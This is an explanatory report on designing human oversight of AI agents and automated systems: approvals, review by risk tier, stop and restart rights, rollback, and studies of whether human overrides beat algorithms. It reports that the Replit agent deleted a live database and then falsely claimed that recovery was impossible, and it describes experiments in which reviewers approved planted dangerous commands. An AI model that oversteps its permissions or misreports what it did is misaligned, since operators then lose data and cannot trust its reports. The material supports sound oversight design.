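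Two-person approval suits rare actions that are costly and hard to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank details. The second person has to check something independently, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a case where a second check was missing. In July 2012, a technician at Knight, a large US brokerage, copied new trading software to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the trading failure that followed. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its software was conventional automation rather than AI, but a company needs the same controls for both.

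An agent must not approve its own request, but a company can break this rule without noticing. If the agent works through an employee's login, the records will show the employee approving payments she has never seen. An agent that can edit the permission list can approve anything. An agent could also start a second agent and have it approve the request. Giving agents separate identities solves the login problem, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends it, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The framework ties each agent's identity to a supervising agent or user, which makes it possible to trace an action to whoever is accountable for it.

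Singapore launched this framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). According to FutureCIO, it first limits an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then asks companies to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. This order is sensible because if an agent cannot reach the live database, no one has to review requests to delete it. The framework also divides responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams within the company, and calls for contracts with outside suppliers to cover security, performance and data protection. Such a contract might have helped Lemkin's team, who had never imagined that the test and live databases were the same.

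### Reviewing a thousand actions a day

The manufacturer's agent makes 1,000 payments a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can check 180, so the company needs six reviewers. If it has only one, the backlog grows by 820 payments a day and reaches 4,100 by the end of a five-day week. To keep up, she would have to spend only 22 seconds on each payment, which is barely enough time to open the invoice.

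The company could instead review by risk tier, which here means checking only the large payments. Alternatively, it could check a random sample or use exception review, in which a person looks only at the payments the system flags as doubtful.

To compare these, suppose again that 2% of payments are wrong and that a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors in the payments she checks. Of the day's 1,000 payments, 100 are large. An error costs €5,000 in a large payment and €100 in a small one, and errors are equally common in both. Without review, the company loses €11,800 a day. The system flags 10% of payments of each size, and the flagged payments contain three-quarters of the errors. The figures leave out reviewers' wages and the good payments they wrongly reject.

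| Method | Payments reviewed | Hours of review | Errors corrected | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 1,000 | 33.3 | 12 | €7,080 |
| Large payments only | 100 | 3.3 | 1.2 | €6,000 |
| Random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 1.2 | €708 |
| Flagged payments only | 100 | 3.3 | 9 | €5,310 |
| Large or flagged payments | 190 | 6.3 | 9.3 | €6,810 |

Checking the large payments saves more money than checking the flagged ones, even though it corrects about one error a day rather than nine. Doing both gives 96% of the benefit of full review in 19% of the time, a workload one person can almost manage.

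Random sampling saves very little, but it can reveal a batch of errors, like the missed duplicates described earlier, among the unflagged payments that nobody else checks. A sample of 20 a day from the other 810 payments takes 40 minutes to check and should include about two errors over 20 working days. A jump to twenty would be obvious, but a rise to four could be chance.

Risk tiers fail when a company defines risk too narrowly. A fraudster may request a €40 payment to a new account to test whether it works before asking for €40,000. Companies should therefore consider whether an action can be reversed as well as its size. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones, few enough for a reviewer to examine each closely.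 But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. The share would probably be higher for a company that sends money or letters.

### How people approve agents' actions

The assumption that a reviewer corrects 60% of errors is generous for routine approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most are probably safe, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

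Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding routine human approval to the check would have achieved almost nothing in this experiment. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. But these two problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

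People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. They probably did better because bad actions were so common, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many routine ones, as a company's reviewers usually do.

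Yan also tested whether people do better if they write their own permission list. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach, while a group whose requests first went through an automated check blocked 54%. The rules mostly postponed the decision, since people chose "ask" 114 times out of 140 and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules. Some of the overreach was also arguably helpful, which may be why 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The results suggest that a company should settle as many permissions as it can in advance, because every "ask" leaves the decision to somebody who will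 be busier when the request arrives.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss these actions, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained both the knowledge and the habit.

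They also found that an agent's freedom depended far more on who was supervising it than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, while the type of activity explained only 2%. If a company leaves these settings to individuals, some developers will therefore supervise security work closely while others barely supervise it, which is a good reason for the company to set the risk tiers itself.

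As users gain experience with an AI agent, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions are mostly adjustments rather than emergency stops, and they work only when there is time to step in, so a person watching an agent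 may not be able to stop a deletion that takes a second.

The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help, but a company can't rely on them alone, because an agent may misunderstand its task without being uncertain about it.

Approval seems to work better when people judge something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of them may just dislike the proposed design, but they are reading the plans. The manufacturer could ask a manager to approve the day's payment run as a plan, with its total, its largest items and any new suppliers, and use software to enforce the limits on individual payments. It should also watch for people removing approval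 steps. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They may therefore be a poor reason to loosen an approval step.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The server that Knight's technician missed still held Power Peg, an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and it never retested the program. The new software reused an old switch that turned Power Peg on. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server began sending orders with no working check to stop it.

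In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

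Every control that could have limited the damage was missing or disconnected. From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened. An alert needs a named recipient and a required response.

The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked this limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

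Knight had no procedure that told its staff when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there as well and made things worse. The team could not repair the system without finding the fault, but knowing that it was sending orders nobody had asked for was enough reason to disconnect it.

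Stopping the orders did not get rid of the positions, so a company also has to decide in advance what counts as a safe state. For a trading system, this might mean sending no new orders, cancelling open ones and giving a trader authority over the firm's remaining positions. For the manufacturer's agent, it means finishing or cancelling the payment in progress before halting. If the agent marks an invoice as paid but stops before the bank receives the instruction, the supplier goes unpaid and the records don't show it. The EU's AI Act similarly describes a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state.

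### Why restarting should need more authority

The case for letting a junior operator stop a system depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that something is seriously wrong. Let *L* be the further loss that an immediate stop would prevent, after allowing for the disruption, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping is worthwhile when *qL* exceeds (1 − *q*)*C*, or when

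*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose stopping the agent needlessly for an hour costs the manufacturer €2,000 in staff time and late fees, while a faulty agent could send €98,000 to the wrong accounts in that hour. The threshold for stopping it is then a 2% chance of a fault, so an operator who is 95% sure that everything is fine should still stop it. She can't wait for a manager, because the loss grows while she looks for one.

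The same threshold makes restarting much harder to justify than stopping. Once the agent has stopped, another hour's wait costs €2,000, but restarting it with the fault still there risks €98,000. The company should restart it only when the probability of a remaining fault is below 2%. Someone must first know the cause, test the repair and check what the stop left unfinished. Any operator on duty should be able to stop the agent without permission, because a symptom is enough reason to stop it. Restarting it should require the agreement of the manager who owns the process and the engineer who traced the fault. This requirement also protects the operator from pressure by departments waiting for payments.

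With a low threshold, most stops will be needless. At exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 stops would be needless, and together they would cost €98,000, as much as the one justified stop would save. The company has to accept this when it grants operators the right to stop. If it reprimands them for needless stops, they will start waiting until they are sure. If stops become too frequent, it should improve the alerts that prompt them.

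A mistaken stop also does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppliers will hardly notice an hour's delay, but after a week some may refuse to deliver. The operator can limit the harm with a partial stop, such as suspending only payments to new accounts, or only those to the supplier whose invoices look wrong, while clerks pay urgent bills by hand. If stopping could itself be dangerous, as with a system that controls a patient's medication, the company needs a manual fallback before it gives anyone a stop button.

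### Undoing what the agent has done

If the manufacturer holds every payment for a day before the bank releases it, the payments team can cancel a wrong one at almost no cost. This delayed settlement makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible until the hold ends, but suppliers wait a day longer for their money. The hold only helps if someone checks payments during it, so exception review and sampling should take place before the money leaves. Any member of the payments team should be able to cancel a held payment, but releasing one early should need a manager, for the same reason that restarting does.

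Rollback restores a system to an earlier state. After the deletion, the agent produced messages stating that rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin at first believed this, but then tried the rollback and recovered his data. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known how unreliable such statements are. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. That documentation would have helped, since a Replit guide quoted by The Stack stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

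The false message could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. Whoever decides on a reversal should therefore check with the backup system or the supplier whether the data can be restored. The best evidence that a company can restore its data is a recent successful test.

Even a working rollback has limits. According to Replit's later documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and even then it covers only the development database. The live database needs a separate procedure. A rollback also removes every change made after the chosen point. If a shop discovers at 3 p.m. that its agent corrupted the price list at 9 a.m., restoring the 9 a.m. copy of the whole database would delete six hours of customers' orders. The technical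 owner should save the current state before rolling back, and somebody who knows the business should decide which later changes to put back.

Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the company's own systems. Restoring a database doesn't unsend an email or recover money from a stranger's account, so the company may have to pay for the harm instead. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. That was simple because only one customer was involved and he had complained in public. Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, and the SEC noted that some other investors got worse prices as a result while others got better ones. Investors who lost out this way are hard to find. A company that compensates only the people who complain will usually pay too little, so the manager responsible should have a budget and a duty to look for others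 who were harmed.

The hardest part of reversing an automated action is correcting the later decisions that relied on it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays a €60,000 invoice twice. The cash forecast falls, a second agent responds by delaying payment to a different supplier, and that supplier holds back a delivery. Recovering the €60,000 does not pay the second supplier or release the delivery. Somebody has to find every decision the error affected, which is possible only if the company recorded what information each decision used. Few companies seem ready to do that, since only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

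A person who reverses an automated decision may lack the authority, as well as the records, to correct later decisions based on it. When the complaints handler at the hypothetical bank offered the bakery its loan, the original refusal stayed on file. If the bakery later applies for an overdraft, the bank's system may count that refusal against it. The handler can reverse a loan decision but has no power over the overdraft team or its data. The right to correct later decisions therefore has to belong to someone who can require other departments to reopen them.

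## Whether human overrides improve decisions

An override is worth having only if the person's decision turns out better than the AI's recommendation would have. This is hard to check because a company normally sees the result of only the option it chose.

### How to measure an override

For a group of cases, the value of overriding is

*average outcome if the person's decision stands* − *average outcome if the AI's decision stands*.

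Both averages must cover the same cases, namely those in which a person wants to override.

The override rate is much easier to calculate, but it doesn't measure this value. The reviewer in the earlier invoice example rejects about 41 of every 1,000 recommended payments, an override rate of 4.1%, and only 12 of those 41 are wrong. At that same rate, her average override saves the company about €1,300 if a wrong payment costs €5,000, but loses about €110 if it costs €100.

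When a person overrides an AI's decision about a possible duplicate invoice, the company can find out later which was right, because paying an invoice doesn't change whether it is a duplicate. Price overrides are harder to judge, since a shop that cuts the price of a coat never learns how many it would have sold at the old price. Comparing that coat with coats whose prices managers left alone doesn't help much, because managers tend to intervene on products that are already selling badly.

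The best way to test whether overrides improve decisions is to choose randomly which proposed overrides take effect. People wanted to override every case, both where the override took effect and where it didn't, so any large difference in results comes from the overrides themselves. A company can do this when setting the price of a coat, but it shouldn't randomly cancel an override that might prevent serious harm.

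### Zalando's two experiments

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two such experiments at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, where three of the four authors worked. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and its prices take effect automatically. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override a price, but only to lower it. An override applies the same discount in every country. Overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

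Before the first experiment, Zalando ranked the managers' overrides by how much profit margin it forecast each would gain or lose compared with the algorithm's price. To limit the commercial risk, it experimented only on the worse half of the ranking, which left 32,897 products in 12 countries. It randomised groups of similar products because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides in a random half of the groups and allowed them in the other half. The managers did not know about the experiment.

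The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, or about five million combinations of product and country. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, regardless of its rank. Managers had overridden about 7% of these combinations, and the table shows results only for those.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
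| First experiment: worse-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The better-ranked overrides clearly raised profit. Without them, the products they applied to made only €68 for every €100 they made with them. Blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so blocking them all was more likely to hurt Zalando than to help it.

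The 237% rise in profit applies only to products with badly ranked overrides over 15 days, not to Zalando as a whole. Huelden and colleagues calculated it by dividing the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss the products would have made with the overrides in place. A 237% rise therefore means that products that would have lost €100 earned €137 instead, while products that would have earned €100 earned €337.

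The change was probably from a loss to a profit. Huelden and colleagues split these products into two halves by rank and report that, with the overrides in place, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. Their figures imply that the profit or loss was about eight times larger in the worse half. If the worse half lost money, the products lost money overall. Either way, the starting amount was small compared with the change, which makes the percentage look large.

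In the second experiment, blocking overrides with similarly poor rankings raised profit by 11%, which could easily be chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but the estimated gain was also much smaller than in the first experiment, perhaps because the managers' discounts were not as deep.

Both experiments may also make the algorithm look better than it is. Managers often discount products to clear excess stock, and blocking those discounts cut sales by as much as 65%. Zalando still had the unsold clothes, and two weeks is too short to learn what it eventually got for them.

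### Predicting which overrides will help

Zalando's ranking uses only information the company has before an override takes effect. Suppose a coat and a pair of boots each cost a shop €50 and sold for €100 last week. A guardrail stops the pricing system from cutting any price by more than 20% in a week, so the system prices both at €80. It forecasts that 30 of each will sell at that price, for a profit of €900 on each product.

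A manager wants to sell the coat for €70. At that price, the forecast is 70 sales and a profit of €1,400, so her override should increase profit by €500. She also wants to sell the boots for €60. The forecast is 50 sales and a profit of €500, so that override should reduce profit by €400. A filter based on these figures would allow the coat override and block the boots override.

A pricing algorithm can predict more profit from a manager's price than from its own if a guardrail prevents it from choosing the manager's price, as happened with the coat. Huelden and colleagues believe that something similar explains the good overrides at Zalando, where the algorithm also has limits on weekly price changes and on discounts. Those limits exist because forecasts can be badly wrong, and the manager's judgement gives the company a reason to exceed them. They suggest that the bad overrides come mainly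 from overconfidence and from setting the same discount in every country.

The filter can't account for information missing from the forecast. Even if the manager knows that a celebrity is about to wear those boots on television, her override would still rank badly. But the company can use the predicted loss to work out how much her knowledge would have to be worth. At €60, the boots have to sell more than 90 pairs to beat the profit expected from the algorithm's recommendation. The company can safely block the override if she expects to sell 55, but if she expects 200 and can explain why, she should be able to appeal to someone who can approve it.

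Zalando already had a second person approving overrides, but this did not separate good overrides from bad ones. Pricing managers approved them in batches that could contain thousands of products, and checked only whether the overall discount level suited the country. A filter can check each product separately. It also moves real authority from the category managers to whoever maintains the forecast and sets the threshold, so the company should decide deliberately who that is.

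A company that uses such a filter should still let a small random share of the blocked overrides take effect. Otherwise it will never find out if the filter starts blocking good ones. Managers may also stop looking for products to correct if they know that someone is cancelling their prices, which Zalando's managers didn't know.

### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool chose parts to remove from stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

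Merchants' overrides increased profit on parts whose sales were still growing and reduced it on mature and declining ones. Per part and store, the gain on growing parts was roughly three times the loss on the others. Overrides still reduced profit overall, so growing parts must have been a small minority. One possible reason for the difference is that a tool has little sales history to learn from when a part is new to the market, but years of it when the part is old. Merchants may also find it hard to give up a part that used to sell well.

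A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' overrides increased profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. These merchants corrected the demand forecast that an algorithm used to set the inventory, rather than deciding what to stock themselves. That may be why they did better, since they could add what they knew about demand without weighing it against the cost of holding stock. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

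The later experiment also reveals when a correction makes a forecast better. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the change that a merchant makes, so that the error afterwards is ε + η. The variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

If merchants made changes at random, the covariance would be zero and the changes would only add noise. Their changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), because they must correct the algorithm's errors enough to make up for the noise they add. A merchant can therefore know something useful and still make the forecasts worse. At the chain, var(η) was about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181. It was about −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance.

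When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by the previous year's gross margin, the top 20% accounted for 97% of the gain in profit from overrides. Overrides lost money on parts between the 10th and 40th percentiles. If merchants had overridden only the top 30%, the gain would have been about 7% larger, with far less work. Growing parts again stood out, with merchants cutting the average squared forecast error by more than half for these parts but barely changing it for established ones.

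The results also illustrate why the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides help. Merchants overrode the recommendations for 82% of established parts with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Their overrides raised profit on the high-margin parts but made no clear difference to profit on the low-margin ones.

### Earlier evidence on sales forecasts

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts their software produced, and at a food manufacturer they adjusted 91%. At the three companies that weren't retailers, these adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

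Whether staff raised or lowered a forecast mattered a great deal. More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies should have been downward. If staff had only been able to lower forecasts, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. They advise more care with upward adjustments rather than a ban, which most companies would find unrealistic.

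Large adjustments also helped more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that changing a forecast a lot takes nerve, so people do it only when they have reliable information. Many small changes seemed to serve mainly to show that the forecaster was doing something. This finding is not a reason for companies to encourage bigger changes, because a person who doubles a small change to get it past a size threshold knows no more than before.

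At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately more than the shop expects to sell. The retailer called both that estimate and expected sales "forecasts". A company should check that its staff and its AI are estimating the same thing before concluding that its staff are worse.

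*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Large downward adjustments again did well, and upward ones did worse. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

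The finding about direction probably applies mainly where optimism biases people's judgment in one direction. Zalando's managers could only lower prices, so direction can't explain why some of their overrides did so much better than others. A company needs to check which way its own staff tend to err.

### Hiring managers who make exceptions

An override of a hiring recommendation is harder to test, because the company never employs the applicants it rejects. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, got round this by comparing managers with each other. They studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs that had introduced an online test rating applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whoever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired.

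Given similar applicants, managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those hires should have stayed longer. Early departures matter in these jobs because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the working paper by its publisher, the US research organisation NBER, reports that the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%.

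The managers might have wanted people who worked faster, even if they left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour and found no sign of it. The data don't include job offers, which is a bigger weakness. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. The study also wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments at Zalando and the car-parts retailers.

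### Bail judges

The most detailed study of individual overriders, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*), examines judges in a large US city who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. The judges can override the recommendation for any reason. In the 2023 version of the paper, 62 judges did so in 18% of 37,855 cases.

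A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. A bank has the same problem, since it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Angelova and colleagues estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released. They can do this because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of their defendants, and 12%, 13% and 13.5% of those they release commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so 14% is a fair estimate.

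Angelova and colleagues then repeat this using only the defendants with the lowest risk scores. Suppose the line for the safest 80% ends at 11%. The algorithm would have had a misconduct rate of 11% if it had released exactly those people. The judge who released 80% had a rate of 12%, one percentage point worse than the algorithm. The researchers do this at many score cut-offs, compare every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, and correct for chance variation.

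Comparing them at the same release rate matters because a judge might override the algorithm just to be stricter. Such overrides reflect a different cut-off and don't mean that she misjudges who is risky. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses more loans than the system recommends may be good at spotting bad borrowers but be applying a cut-off that only the credit committee has the right to set.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, they increased misconduct among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this estimate is less certain. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released, so the judges were detaining people who were on average safer than those they released.

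These estimates depend on extending a line to cases that nobody observed. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumes the best case for the judges. Even then, at least 87% of the judges do worse than the algorithm. Without using the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share from 0% to 98%.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the other judges and had similar experience, politics and demographics, but they were less likely to have worked in the police. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in almost the same way, so the difference in performance seems to come from how they used other information.

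The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with warning signs that did predict it. They relied more on cash bail, which requires a judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and less often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, they put more weight than the better judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, addiction and money.

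The two groups also reacted differently to shocking cases. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release from an earlier charge. A different judge had usually released that person, and the crime revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. In the shifts that followed, the weaker judges' release rate still fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The overrides therefore depended partly on another defendant's case.

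### How much of this applies to companies

These judges had little chance to get information the algorithm didn't have. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A loan officer who has time to phone the baker and ask about three months without takings can learn more. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for reviewers who can investigate.

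The law also gave the judges a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, whereas companies often have several aims at once. A manager who waives a fee for an angry customer reduces this month's profit but may keep the customer for years. A test that measures only this month's profit will count that override as a mistake.

Even in criminal justice, there is limited evidence on when judges' overrides help, according to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on AI in judicial decisions. They also warn that an algorithm can predict better than judges do without improving the decisions of judges who use it as advice. The tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

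Reviewers in companies probably also differ widely in how well they override algorithms. Angelova and colleagues found that such differences between judges persisted when they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second. If reviewers in companies differ as much, it makes little sense to give them all the same right to override. A company could let people with good records override freely and ask the others to get a second opinion.

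A company would need many cases to tell individual decision-makers apart. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rely on, even with an average of about 600 cases each. A company with few cases would do better to start by comparing types of decision, such as those about new and old products.

### When to allow overrides

Overrides are most likely to improve decisions when the person has information the system lacks. Overrides for car parts with growing sales fit this pattern. So does a finding in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of a large retailer, that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Managers made forecasts worse when they responded to pressure from stakeholders or to badly designed incentives. A company can ask people who override the system what information it lacked. In a lending decision,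 "the main customer is insolvent" may be new information, while "this looks too risky" is only a different opinion about the same data.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Most reviewers in companies make decisions, so a company shouldn't assume that adding a person to a good system will improve the results.

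The value of overrides also changes as systems improve. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's simple scoring system with a more sophisticated one, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%. Language models may have a larger effect, because they can read emails, notes and news reports that older pricing and lending systems could not use. A manager who overrides because of a trade press article no longer has private information if the system has read it too, although what she saw on a visit to the supplier is still private until she writes it down. A company should therefore measure the value of overrides again after any major change to its AI.

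The size and direction of a change can help a company decide how to handle it. If small changes gain little, the company can stop people making them and save the time. Large changes to forecasts have a better record, but a large change still deserves a closer look because more depends on it. The company can also require stronger evidence when people move a decision in the direction they usually err, such as raising a sales forecast before a promotion.

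Better feedback should also help reviewers, but these studies offer less evidence for this because none of them tested it. Ordinary results don't show whether an override helped. For example, a category manager at Zalando can see how many coats she sold after cutting the price, and she will usually have sold more than the week before. She can't see how much profit the algorithm's price would have made, so an override that lowers profit can look like a success every week. The company can give her that comparison by randomly cancelling a small share of her overrides.

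## Why reviewers accept or reject recommendations

Suppose the regional credit manager at the hypothetical bank upholds nearly every refusal that loan officers refer to her. She may know nothing about the firms beyond their scores, or she may trust the system more than her own judgement. She may expect trouble if she grants a loan against its advice and the firm defaults. Or she may have 40 referrals to clear by five o'clock and too little time to examine each one.

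Reviewers can make the same decision because of what they know, how much they trust the system, how a mistake would affect them, or how much time they have, and each cause needs a different remedy. A bank could give a manager the applicants' files, show her where the system tends to go wrong, change how it treats her mistakes, or send her fewer cases. A training course on the limits of AI would do little to help a manager who already doubts a recommendation but is afraid to overrule it.

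### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer should usually accept a system's recommendation if she has only the information the system used and no reason to think she can use that information better. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and its clearest sign is that a reviewer has better evidence in front of her and doesn't use it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants monitored the instruments alone, while others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid were worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid didn't flag (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

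Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely too little on an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after five experiments in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

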